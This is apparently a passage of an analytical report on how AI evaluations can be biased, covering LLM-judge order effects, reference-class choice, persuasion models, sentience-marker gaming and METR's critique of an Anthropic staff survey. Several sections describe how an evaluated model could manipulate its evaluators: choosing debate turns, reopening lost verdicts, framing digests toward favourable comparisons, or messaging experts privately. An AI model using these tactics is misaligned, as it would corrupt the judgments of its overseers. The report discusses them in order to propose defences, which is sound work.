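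*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also reports how far the first answer's share of wins differed from half for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer cannot assume that a cheaper model from the same family will judge as evenly. Reasoning before the verdict seems to make judges more consistent. When the two answers were swapped, a small Qwen 3 model kept its verdict 83% of the time without written reasoning and 91% of the time with it (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025).

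A judge may give different verdicts on the same two answers even when they are shown in the same order, so not every verdict that changes after a swap is due to position bias. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict. The answer that Yagubyan counts as first won the majority on 72% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini.

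Only the 72% differs significantly from an even split. However, 29 tasks are too few to rule out an order effect in the other judge, whose 59% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The paper's description of the test is also a problem, because Yagubyan randomised the order across the 50 trials yet treats "response A" as the first answer throughout. If A was instead one fixed answer, a majority for it could mean only that the judge thought it was better.

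Close pairs produce most of the inconsistency, as the model predicts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges compared texts that people had already rated, and position bias appeared mostly between texts with similar ratings. A judge's consistency on pairs with very different ratings predicted well how closely it reproduced the human ranking, while its consistency on close pairs predicted this poorly. The average rate of reversals can therefore make a judge look unreliable just because its pairs were hard to separate.

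The direction of the order effect may depend on the quality of the options. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) had models choose between job applicants' résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which the preference reversed varied between models. The researchers selected colour pairs on which order had already changed the choice, so the colour results illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

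### Order within a scoring guide

A judge can show position bias even when it sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges a rubric that listed the possible scores and described each one. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. On a five-point scale, a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose nearly evenly among the positions.

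The order of the criteria also changed the scores when a judge rated several criteria at once. These shifts can change which answer a developer selects. When Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same prompt, reordering the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Averaging scores over a few random orders removes much of the order effect. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and carefully balancing the orders worked no better than shuffling them randomly. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the judges with a strong bias.

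### What the evaluated system can exploit

If the developer randomises the display order and gives M no access to the script that does so, M has little chance to exploit the judge's bias towards one position. It has more opportunity in interactive formats, where it can answer a rival or a critic and might try to speak last. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows mathematically how speaking last can help, since a debater can make bolder claims when the opponent can't respond. It also suggests reversing the speaking order as a check. If the result changes considerably, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

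Experiments have produced conflicting results on which turn is better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports an advantage for the second debater. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI agents took turns discussing a question before settling on a majority answer, and a strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. A system that can choose its turn, or decide when the exchange ends, could use whichever advantage applies. Fixing the number of turns and randomising who starts would prevent this, as would having both sides submit their arguments at the same time.

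M might also gain if it could reopen a judge's verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges of 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the original question changed 1% of the verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Challenges in favour of the losing answer reversed 49%. Among the reversals that could be compared with human preferences, 64% made the verdict worse. With the most effective type of challenge, the judges' agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%.

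In a second test, the researchers ignored the judge's verdict when choosing which answer each challenge would favour. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts but did not move towards the favoured answer overall, choosing it 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request. They therefore abandoned a verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it. The ranking of the six named systems stayed the same when the researchers pooled all types of challenge, whereas six of eight entries had changed position in the first test.

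M could still benefit from reversals despite the lack of overall steering, because it would have no reason to challenge verdicts it had won. If it lost half of its comparisons and could reopen only those, a reversal rate of 19.4% would raise its win rate from 50% to about 60%, and a rate of 49% would raise it to about 75%. The judges' stated confidence was not a useful sign that a verdict might be reversed, as it was at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, including those they later reversed. Both judges are old models, so current ones may behave differently.

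The simplest protection is to record the first verdict and give the evaluated system no further access to the judge. A developer that wants appeals to correct real mistakes could send the case to a new judge that has not seen the first verdict, since earlier scores can influence LLM judges. The developer could also reopen the system's wins as often as its losses.

### The choice of comparison items

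A ranking can also depend on which answers the evaluators compare. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one strength, so a competitor's expected rating should be the same whichever rivals it meets. But suppose model M beats model N 60% of the time, N beats model P 60% of the time, and P beats M 60% of the time. No set of strengths fits these results. M will rank high if it mostly meets N and low if it mostly meets P.

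LLM judges sometimes contradict themselves when comparing three options in pairs, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Pair Difficulty Matters* attributes these contradictions largely to indecision. Judges that changed more verdicts when the order of the two options was swapped also produced more of these contradictions, with a correlation of 0.93. Removing near-ties might therefore resolve many of them.

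The other items can also change how good an answer seems. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* cites evidence that people rate a song more highly when it is on a playlist of bad songs than when it is on one of great songs. An average answer from M might likewise impress an evaluator who has just read several poor ones.

With too few comparisons, there may be no meaningful ranking. Butler and Whelan explain that if M wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite, and that if two groups of models are never compared with each other, the data don't determine which group is stronger. A developer could give M a perfect record by pairing it only with weak models, but that record would be little evidence of how M compares with strong ones. M rarely chooses its opponents, so the developer has more opportunity than M to influence a ranking this way.

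### Correcting for order

Counterbalancing, or showing each order equally often, is the most direct remedy. A developer can show an LLM judge the same pair in both orders, but human evaluators may remember the pair, so it is better to show each order to half of them. The average will favour the better answer as long as both answers gain equally from coming first.

The assumption that both answers gain equally from coming first can fail. M's win rates of 69% in first place and 45% in second could also occur if the two answers were equally good but M's gained 0.8 in log-odds from coming first while N's gained only 0.2. M's average would still be 57.0%, so M would appear to be better. An impressive opening might have this effect if it worked best on an evaluator who had not yet read the other answer. Randomising the order would not remove this advantage, so M could still benefit from a style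 that suits first place.

Averaging the two orders also understates differences, especially when the order effect is strong. With an order effect of 2, M's quality advantage of 0.3 would give it an average win rate of only 53.2%. Some judges have a strong order effect. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and that position was the second on 794 of them.

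*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaged results generally do not fit any single set of strengths, so the choice of comparisons matters again. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the order effect is 2. The averaged results put A ahead of C by 183 Elo points if the judge compares them directly, but by only 157 if the developer adds the A–B and B–C gaps. The true difference is 347 points.

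A developer can count a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and treat inconsistent verdicts as ties. This assumes that an inconsistent judge has no preference, but Yin and colleagues found that it often has one. At temperature 0, which makes a model's choices almost deterministic, the models chose by position on nearly all the selected colour pairs. When the researchers raised the temperature so that the choices varied, and repeated the question many times in both orders, the models significantly preferred one colour in 8 of 12 cases. Position had hidden that preference at the lower temperature. Giving the models the option to declare a tie did not eliminate the order effect. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges that could declare ties still gave inconsistent verdicts after 31.4% of swaps on average.

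How the developer scores ties also matters. In the worked example, if the judge's two verdicts are independent, it picks M's answer twice for 31% of pairs, N's answer twice for 17%, and contradicts itself on the other 52%. Counting each tie as half a win gives M 57.0%, the same as averaging. Dropping the ties gives M 65%, which exaggerates its advantage. Under this model, dropping them doubles the log-odds, here from 0.3 to 0.6.

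Statistical correction estimates the order effect and subtracts it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend this over running more comparisons, because extra data cannot remove a bias that the ranking model does not account for, and fitting a better model takes few resources. Cai and colleagues fit a separate order effect for each judge and have collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, covering every benchmark in both orders.

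The comparisons must make it possible to separate order from quality. If M always comes first and its rivals never meet one another, M's wins could be due to either. Showing some pairs in both orders solves this, and so can a loop of comparisons. If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, the sum of the three log-odds is

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma)+(\theta_B-\theta_C+\gamma)+(\theta_C-\theta_A+\gamma)=3\gamma$$

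The strengths cancel, which leaves only the order effect.

This calculation depends on $\gamma$ being the same for every pair. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposes letting it vary with the competitors' strength, because strong chess players may make better use of the first move. The reversal that Yin and colleagues observed would cause more trouble, because if a judge tends to favour the first of two good answers and the second of two poor ones, a single estimate could be near zero even though both groups of verdicts were biased. A developer can check for this by estimating the order effect separately for strong and weak answers. Randomising the order as well makes the ranking less dependent on the accuracy of that estimate.

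## The choice of reference class and baseline

The nine experts judging M could ignore every anchor and still give very different answers, because estimating from a reference class requires deciding which past cases M resembles. M is a research tool, a language model that does well on tests, and the newest system to take over work from junior staff. The base rates for these three classes may differ widely.

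### One case in many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866 with invented statistics in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures can both be true, but an Englishman with consumption would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one he used.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If someone had counted how consumptive English people fare in Madeira, that figure would replace the other two. Often nobody has made such a count, and the rule doesn't determine which class to use when two merely overlap. Each added detail also leaves fewer past cases, until the class contains only the man himself and has no base rate. In 2007 Alan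 Hájek argued that the other main accounts of probability face the same problem, except for versions so permissive that they give almost no guidance. An expert therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgment.

Reference classes are still useful. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) contrasted the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own plan, with the outside view, in which they look at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman was once on a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

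The usual objection is that people can choose a class to suit the conclusion they want. Forecasters sometimes call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". For example, the philosopher Jonathan Birch compares AI companions to opioids, which relieve real suffering but can cause worse, and concludes that the companies should have to prove their products safe. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, offers pets as a rival comparison. Suppose some owners had illusions about their animals' minds and neglected human company as a result. The post doubts that pet sellers would then bear the same burden of proof, and concludes that quick analogies do little to settle who should bear it.

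### Three estimates for M

Suppose that three of the experts each pick a different class for M. All the counts are invented.

| Past cases | Event within three months | Count | Estimate | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that the developer gave its research teams | The tool replaced an entry-level researcher | 0 of 12 | 7% | 0.4% to 21% |
| Models that matched junior staff on the developer's tests | The model replaced an entry-level researcher | 3 of 10 | 33% | 14% to 56% |
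| Kinds of routine research work that staff handed to models | The models took over the work | 7 of 9 | 73% | 49% to 91% |

Each estimate comes from the rule of succession:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of past cases and $s$ is the number in which the event happened. The rule assumes that every probability was equally plausible before seeing the cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not, so 0 of 12 gives 1/14 rather than 0.

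With a release threshold of 15%, M passes under the first class and fails under the other two. An anchor would have to be very strong to have as large an effect as the choice of class. If an expert's own estimate is 33%, an anchor of 2% with a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 24%, which is still above the threshold. Lowering it to 7% would require a weight of 0.84, close to the highest that Jacowitz and Kahneman found for any of their questions and well above the 0.53 for stated hotel prices.

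The credible intervals don't reveal the problem either. The first and third don't overlap, because each covers only the uncertainty that remains after the expert has chosen a class. More cases of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make them converge.

An auditor checking the first expert's estimate would find the counts and arithmetic correct. The auditor could object that the 12 tools were much weaker than M, but could also object to the second class because tests leave out much of the job, and to the third because routine work is easier than a whole post. These are reasonable arguments about relevance, but none of them exposes a mistake that the expert would have to correct.

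M could influence the choice with a true description. Its digest might introduce M as "the latest research tool for the developer's teams", which would suggest the first class even if staff removed every figure from the digest. The calculation does not show how many experts would follow this suggestion.

### The choice of baseline

A baseline is the person, tool or earlier model that evaluators compare the evaluated system with. Suppose the evaluated system, M, solves 40% of a set of research tasks, a novice with a search engine solves 10%, a specialist solves 80%, and M's predecessor solves 36%. M solves four times as many tasks as the novice, half as many as the specialist and slightly more than its predecessor. All three descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different levels of concern.

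Comparing each version with its predecessor can hide a large total gain, because the baseline moves with every release. If each version scores four percentage points higher than the last, no single release looks like a large step, but after ten releases the score has risen by 40 points. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each version with one fixed model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters in a real evaluation. Novices answered biology questions either with language models or with only ordinary internet access. On a virology test, those with models scored more than five times as high as those without (0.277 versus 0.051), but on a long-form virology task the two groups scored about the same. The novices with models also often did about as well as human experts or better, and they often matched or beat the models working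 alone. Depending on the baseline, a reader might therefore conclude that models help novices greatly, that they bring novices up to expert level, or that on some tests the novice adds little to the model.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on how it is calculated. The study's headline result is that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but it also gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% and just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The larger figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exceeds the ratio of accuracies whenever accuracy improves.

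Small details can make a baseline stronger or weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups could read discussion forums, but neither could post questions. The trial measured how much a model helps novices who cannot ask other people for help online, and its advantage might be smaller for those who can.

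### A safety threshold with a disputed baseline

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, a threshold in its safety policy. That judgment requires a baseline, which is the pace before the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

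METR, an outside evaluator, then made its own comparison in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using the company's progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as the baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that capability scores for Anthropic's own models had since grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This moved the estimate from close to the threshold to well short of it.

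METR offers two explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

The threshold also raises the question of how fast progress would have been without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase of 0.9 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

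METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document from the day before said the company's newest released model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the earlier document concerned a single model, while the announcement concerned the progress Anthropic expected from future models. Someone who read only one of them could easily be misled.

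People chose the comparisons in this case, and nothing suggests that Claude influenced their choice. But the case shows that evaluators with extensive access can reach different conclusions about a threshold without disagreeing about the test scores. Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What reports disclose about human baselines

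Readers often can't tell how strong a human baseline was. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. A score from people who had ten seconds per question means something different from a score from people who had ten minutes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as an earlier model's score or expert judgment.

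*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Fuller disclosure would let readers see which comparison a developer made. But a developer could fully disclose a comparison with novices even when a comparison with specialists would have been more relevant.

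### Persuasion without new evidence

Proposing a reference class can persuade people without telling them new facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) analyse this kind of persuasion mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, the persuader and the audience see the same data, and the persuader only suggests how to interpret it. The audience adopts the suggested interpretation if it makes the data more probable than their default interpretation does.

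In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success was constant applies the rule of succession to all five and gets $(3+1)/(5+2)=57\%$. The persuader claims that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which gives $(3+1)/(3+2)=80\%$.

The false story wins because it fits better. If the chance of success never changed, the exact sequence of two failures and three successes had a probability of

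$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac{1}{60}\approx1.7\%$$

If the chance changed after the second startup, the probability is

$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta\times\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac{1}{12}\approx8.3\%$$

The data are five times as likely under the persuader's story, even though the chance was constant in this example. The persuader split a mixed record at the most convenient point, turning it into two unmixed ones. A longer record offers more places to split, so more data can help the persuader.

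The requirement to fit the data also limits persuasion. By Bayes' rule, the strongest belief that a persuader can produce is

$$\frac{\text{the audience's prior belief}}{\text{probability of the data under the default interpretation}}$$

or certainty, if this comes to more than 100%. Suppose an expert starts with a 30% belief that M could replace a junior researcher, and M then fails a trial project. By default, the expert thinks that a capable model would fail such a project half the time and an incapable one 90% of the time. The probability of failure is therefore $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.9=78\%$, and the expert's estimate drops to $0.15/0.78=19\%$, which still blocks release.

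M's digest might imply that the project was a better test than the expert had supposed. This could raise the expert's belief that M is incapable to at most $0.70/0.78=90\%$, which leaves a 10% estimate that M is capable, and M passes. To reach that maximum, the digest would have to imply that incapable models always fail such projects and capable ones fail only 27% of the time. If it implied that capable models never fail, the failure would have had a probability of only 70%, so the expert would find the default interpretation more convincing and keep it.

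Several of the theory's assumptions suit a model that compares itself with others. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience does not come up with new interpretations and does not take into account that the persuader can choose one after seeing the data. An expert with a few minutes to read a digest may well behave like this. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that the audience does not discount advice from an interested party. This is most plausible when experts do not know that M wrote the digest, though the main results still hold if the audience demands a better fit to the data from biased persuaders.

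Other assumptions of the theory fit less well. M's evaluators may have strong views about which comparisons make sense, while the theory's audience judges interpretations only by how well they fit the data. The persuader chooses the interpretation that best serves its goal. M need not have a goal, but training that rewards favourable judgments could still select for comparisons that help produce them. The persuader also cannot change the data, whereas M produces the work that the experts judge. Once M influences which evidence they see, it has another means of persuasion that the theory does not cover.

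The limit on persuasion is the least secure part of the comparison because it depends on the audience having prior beliefs that the persuader cannot influence directly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that a persuader who could propose both the prior and the interpretation could produce any belief, provided the audience was open to both. A reference class often supplies the prior. If M persuades the expert to start at 7% instead of 30%, it has succeeded before anyone discusses the trial project.

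The theory also implies that a persuader does better with separate private messages than with one public message, because different people find different stories convincing. If each expert can question M alone, M could emphasise the old tools to one and the limits of testing to another. Giving all nine experts on the panel the same written answers would make this harder.

### Sentience markers as a hard case

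Sometimes a well-tested method does not work on the class of system being evaluated, as with tests for sentience, the capacity to feel. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem in an essay carried by YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada.

Scientists cannot observe an animal's pain directly, so they look for behavioural markers. An animal may tend a wound, avoid a place where something hurt it, or give up a valued resource to escape a harmful stimulus that becomes severe enough. No single marker is decisive, but many varied markers together make pain the best explanation. Such evidence helped change opinions about octopuses, crabs and lobsters, which UK law now recognises as sentient.

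A language model can describe fear or pain convincingly because it learned from people's descriptions of their feelings. Andrews and Birch argue that such statements therefore lose their value as evidence, even without any intent to deceive. A company might also train a system to maximise user satisfaction, and users might be more satisfied if they believed the system had feelings. Training would then reward the system for seeming sentient, whether or not it was.

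Bayes' rule shows why the same behaviour can be evidence of sentience in an animal but not in a language model. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an animal is sentient, and then sees a marker that 80% of sentient animals and 10% of non-sentient ones would show. The probability rises to $0.16/(0.16+0.08)=67\%$. If a language model would talk about its fear 95% of the time whether or not it was sentient, an observer who starts at 20% for the model should stay at 20% after hearing it do so.

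Physical markers have the same weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained expressions when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only converts pressure into expressions modelled on human responses, so they are not evidence of pain. Octopuses do not raise this worry because they have not learned from human writing which behaviours people find persuasive.

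Birch has nevertheless helped to adapt an animal test for AI. According to Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, the study he co-authored drew on an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks and recorded how much the crabs would endure before abandoning their shells. Birch cautions in the article that no comprehensive test for AI sentience exists. Trade-offs between pain and reward are also common in human writing, so a model could reproduce them without feeling anything.

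In his 2025 manifesto, Birch argues that behavioural tests of consciousness will not work for these systems and that researchers should look for deeper features of their architecture. He adds a difficulty he calls the Janus problem. Suppose researchers found that a language model had a global workspace, a mechanism for sharing information that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. Some experts would conclude that the model was conscious, and others that the theory was wrong.

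The Meditations on Digital Minds post accepts that gaming is a serious threat but suggests five ways behavioural evidence might still be informative. Developers could filter discussions of consciousness out of the training data, or researchers could test models on material about consciousness withheld from training. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might one day distinguish imitation from other causes of the same behaviour. Researchers could train models to report internal states that can be checked, then ask them about consciousness. They could also ask many variants of a model and see whether the answers agree.

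The last suggestion seems the weakest. Variants that learned from the same human writing could agree because they share a source, much as nine experts can share a bias. Checking reports against known internal states is more promising, because it would show whether the model can report anything about itself accurately. But that accuracy might not extend to feelings, which nobody can check.

The post also disputes the Janus problem. Anyone who gives the global workspace theory some credence should become at least slightly more confident that the model is conscious, even if the discovery also makes them doubt the theory. This answers the claim that the evidence points in opposite directions, but reasonable people could still disagree greatly about how much more confident to become.

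### Fixing classes in advance and reporting several

Staff can limit convenient comparisons by choosing the reference classes and baselines before they see M's results or read anything M wrote about itself. They can register these choices with the rest of the protocol, so that nobody can later pick the 12 old tools because they give 7%.

Staff can still choose a reference class badly, or choose one because they already know roughly what it will show. A sensible class can also become outdated as models improve, but letting staff replace it restores some of the freedom the rule was meant to remove. Thresholds raise the same issue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes. When a developer changes a class, baseline or threshold, it can publish the result under both the old and new versions so readers can see whether the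 change affected the conclusion.

Reporting several classes makes the disagreement visible. If a panel reported 7%, 33% and 73% for M, readers could see that release depended on accepting the first class. The simple average of the three is 38%. An expert who split the remaining weight equally between the other two classes would have to give the first about 83% of the weight for M to pass. The expert would have to defend that weighting, which is easier to examine than a single estimate of 14%.

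Someone still has to decide which classes to list. Adding two classes that closely resemble the first would lower the simple average from 38% to 25% but add little information. A wide spread of estimates may also let decision-makers use whichever one they prefer, unless they have agreed beforehand how to act when the estimates differ.

A track record could help set the weights. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A developer could record which classes best predicted how earlier models performed on hundreds of smaller tasks. To use that record for M's release, the developer would have to assume that replacing a researcher belongs in the same class as those tasks.

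## Question wording and response options in staff surveys

The nine experts so far could write down any percentage, but a developer that surveys its own staff often gives them a few boxes to tick. The choice of boxes, the questionnaire's title and a colleague's follow-up message can all influence the answers, even if everyone has sensible past cases in mind.

### What a scale suggests to the person answering

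Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

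Few people keep count of the hours they spend watching television, so they estimate, using the response scale as a guide. According to Schwarz et al. (1991), people assume that the middle of a scale represents average behaviour and the ends represent extremes. People who consider themselves average viewers therefore tick a box near the middle, whatever number of hours is printed there. The range of hours on the scale also affected how people later compared themselves with others.

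The numbers on a rating scale can change people's answers even when the verbal labels stay the same. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues asked German adults to rate their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose the midpoint or below, compared with only 13% when it ran from −5 to 5. People seem to interpret "not at all successful" as a lack of success when it is paired with 0, but as outright failure when it is paired with a negative number.

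These experiments concern television and life success, so the size of the effects may not carry over to forecasts about AI, but the reasoning probably does. An expert who can't decide between 5% and 30% for M may take the response options as a sign of what colleagues consider normal, much as people take an anchor as a hint.

Boxes also discard information. Suppose M's developer replaces the free percentage with boxes, the lowest of which is "under 50%", and all nine experts tick that one. The developer can't tell whether their estimates are all 2%, in which case M should pass the 15% threshold, or all 40%, in which case it should not.

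### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic included a lowest response option of this kind in a survey of 16 staff in early 2026. Its February risk report used the survey as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic shared the survey questions and other non-public material with METR for a review of that argument, which METR published in May.

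The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, a stricter tier in its safety policy. In the opening line, it told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The label on the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

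Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question as intended, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it more accurate to report 15 answers of "unlikely" after follow-up and one missing answer, and expected Anthropic to correct the text.

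METR called an issue significant if it introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

| Feature of the survey | METR's rating | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer covers everything under 50% | Significant | Hides the difference between 1% and 49% |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Could raise or lower estimates |
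| Title, opening line and table label | Minor | May encourage answers that rule the capability out |
| Follow-up with only the five who gave higher answers | Minor | May lower the number of high answers |
| Only 16 responses | Minor | Weakens the evidence |

The coarseness of the lowest option, "under 50%", is the hardest of these flaws to excuse. A claim that a risk is very low needs more support than 15 people who each think the event is less likely than not. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting staff write any percentage. Letting staff write a percentage seems better because some people avoid the options at the ends of a scale. Adding a new lowest option could therefore lead more people to choose "under 50%" even if no one's opinion had changed.

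Nobody measured how much the title and label influenced the answers. METR did not think it inappropriate to tell staff the purpose of the survey, and the opening line referred to ruling the level in as well as out. Some employees might also overstate a model's abilities because they worry about releasing it. The table label is more one-sided, because respondents learn from it what the company expects before they answer. METR recommended neutral wording.

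It also recommended a larger sample and a fuller description of how long respondents had used the model. If the 15 who answered were a random sample of staff, up to 18% of all staff could hold the opposite view, at the 95% confidence level. More responses would narrow that range but would not correct the wording.

### Following up only the surprising answers

Checking whether people understood a question is good practice, but checking only the answers on one side introduces a bias even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of 16 staff think a replacement is at least 50% likely, and everyone has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong side. On average, 4.8 people will give a high answer, 3.6 who mean it and 1.2 by mistake. A tactful follow-up with only these people removes the 1.2 mistakes but misses the 0.4 people who meant to give a high answer and ticked "unlikely". The final count therefore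 averages 3.6, below the true four.

The loss in this example is small, but it always goes in the same direction, and any pressure adds to it. If a third of the remaining 3.6 people backed down when a colleague questioned them, the count would fall to 2.4. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its five respondents hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic's explanation may well be correct, but if several of the five misread the question, some of the other 11 may have too. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have shown whether any had in mind a harder threshold than Anthropic meant.

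### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found the evidence in the original report inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it and scores on a capability index, which METR found informative but not sufficient.

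Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of public use can confirm that a decision turned out well, but the people making the decision had to rely mainly on the survey.

The protocol in this case had weaknesses, but the case gives no evidence that Opus 4.6 exploited them. Staff wrote the title, chose the response options and sent the follow-up messages. The respondents' experience of working with the model presumably shaped their answers, as it should, and METR reported no sign that the model had behaved in a way meant to lower their estimates.

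METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether a model could replace a researcher, when AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing anyone completely. For example, models might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Staff could then correctly answer "unlikely" even as the danger the question was meant to track was growing. This objection became more important later in the year.

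### How well people judge their own gains from AI

METR doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately because of a trial it had run in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed on average that AI had made them about 20% faster, overestimating its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

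The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero change. The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The gap between perceived and actual speed may also have changed. METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

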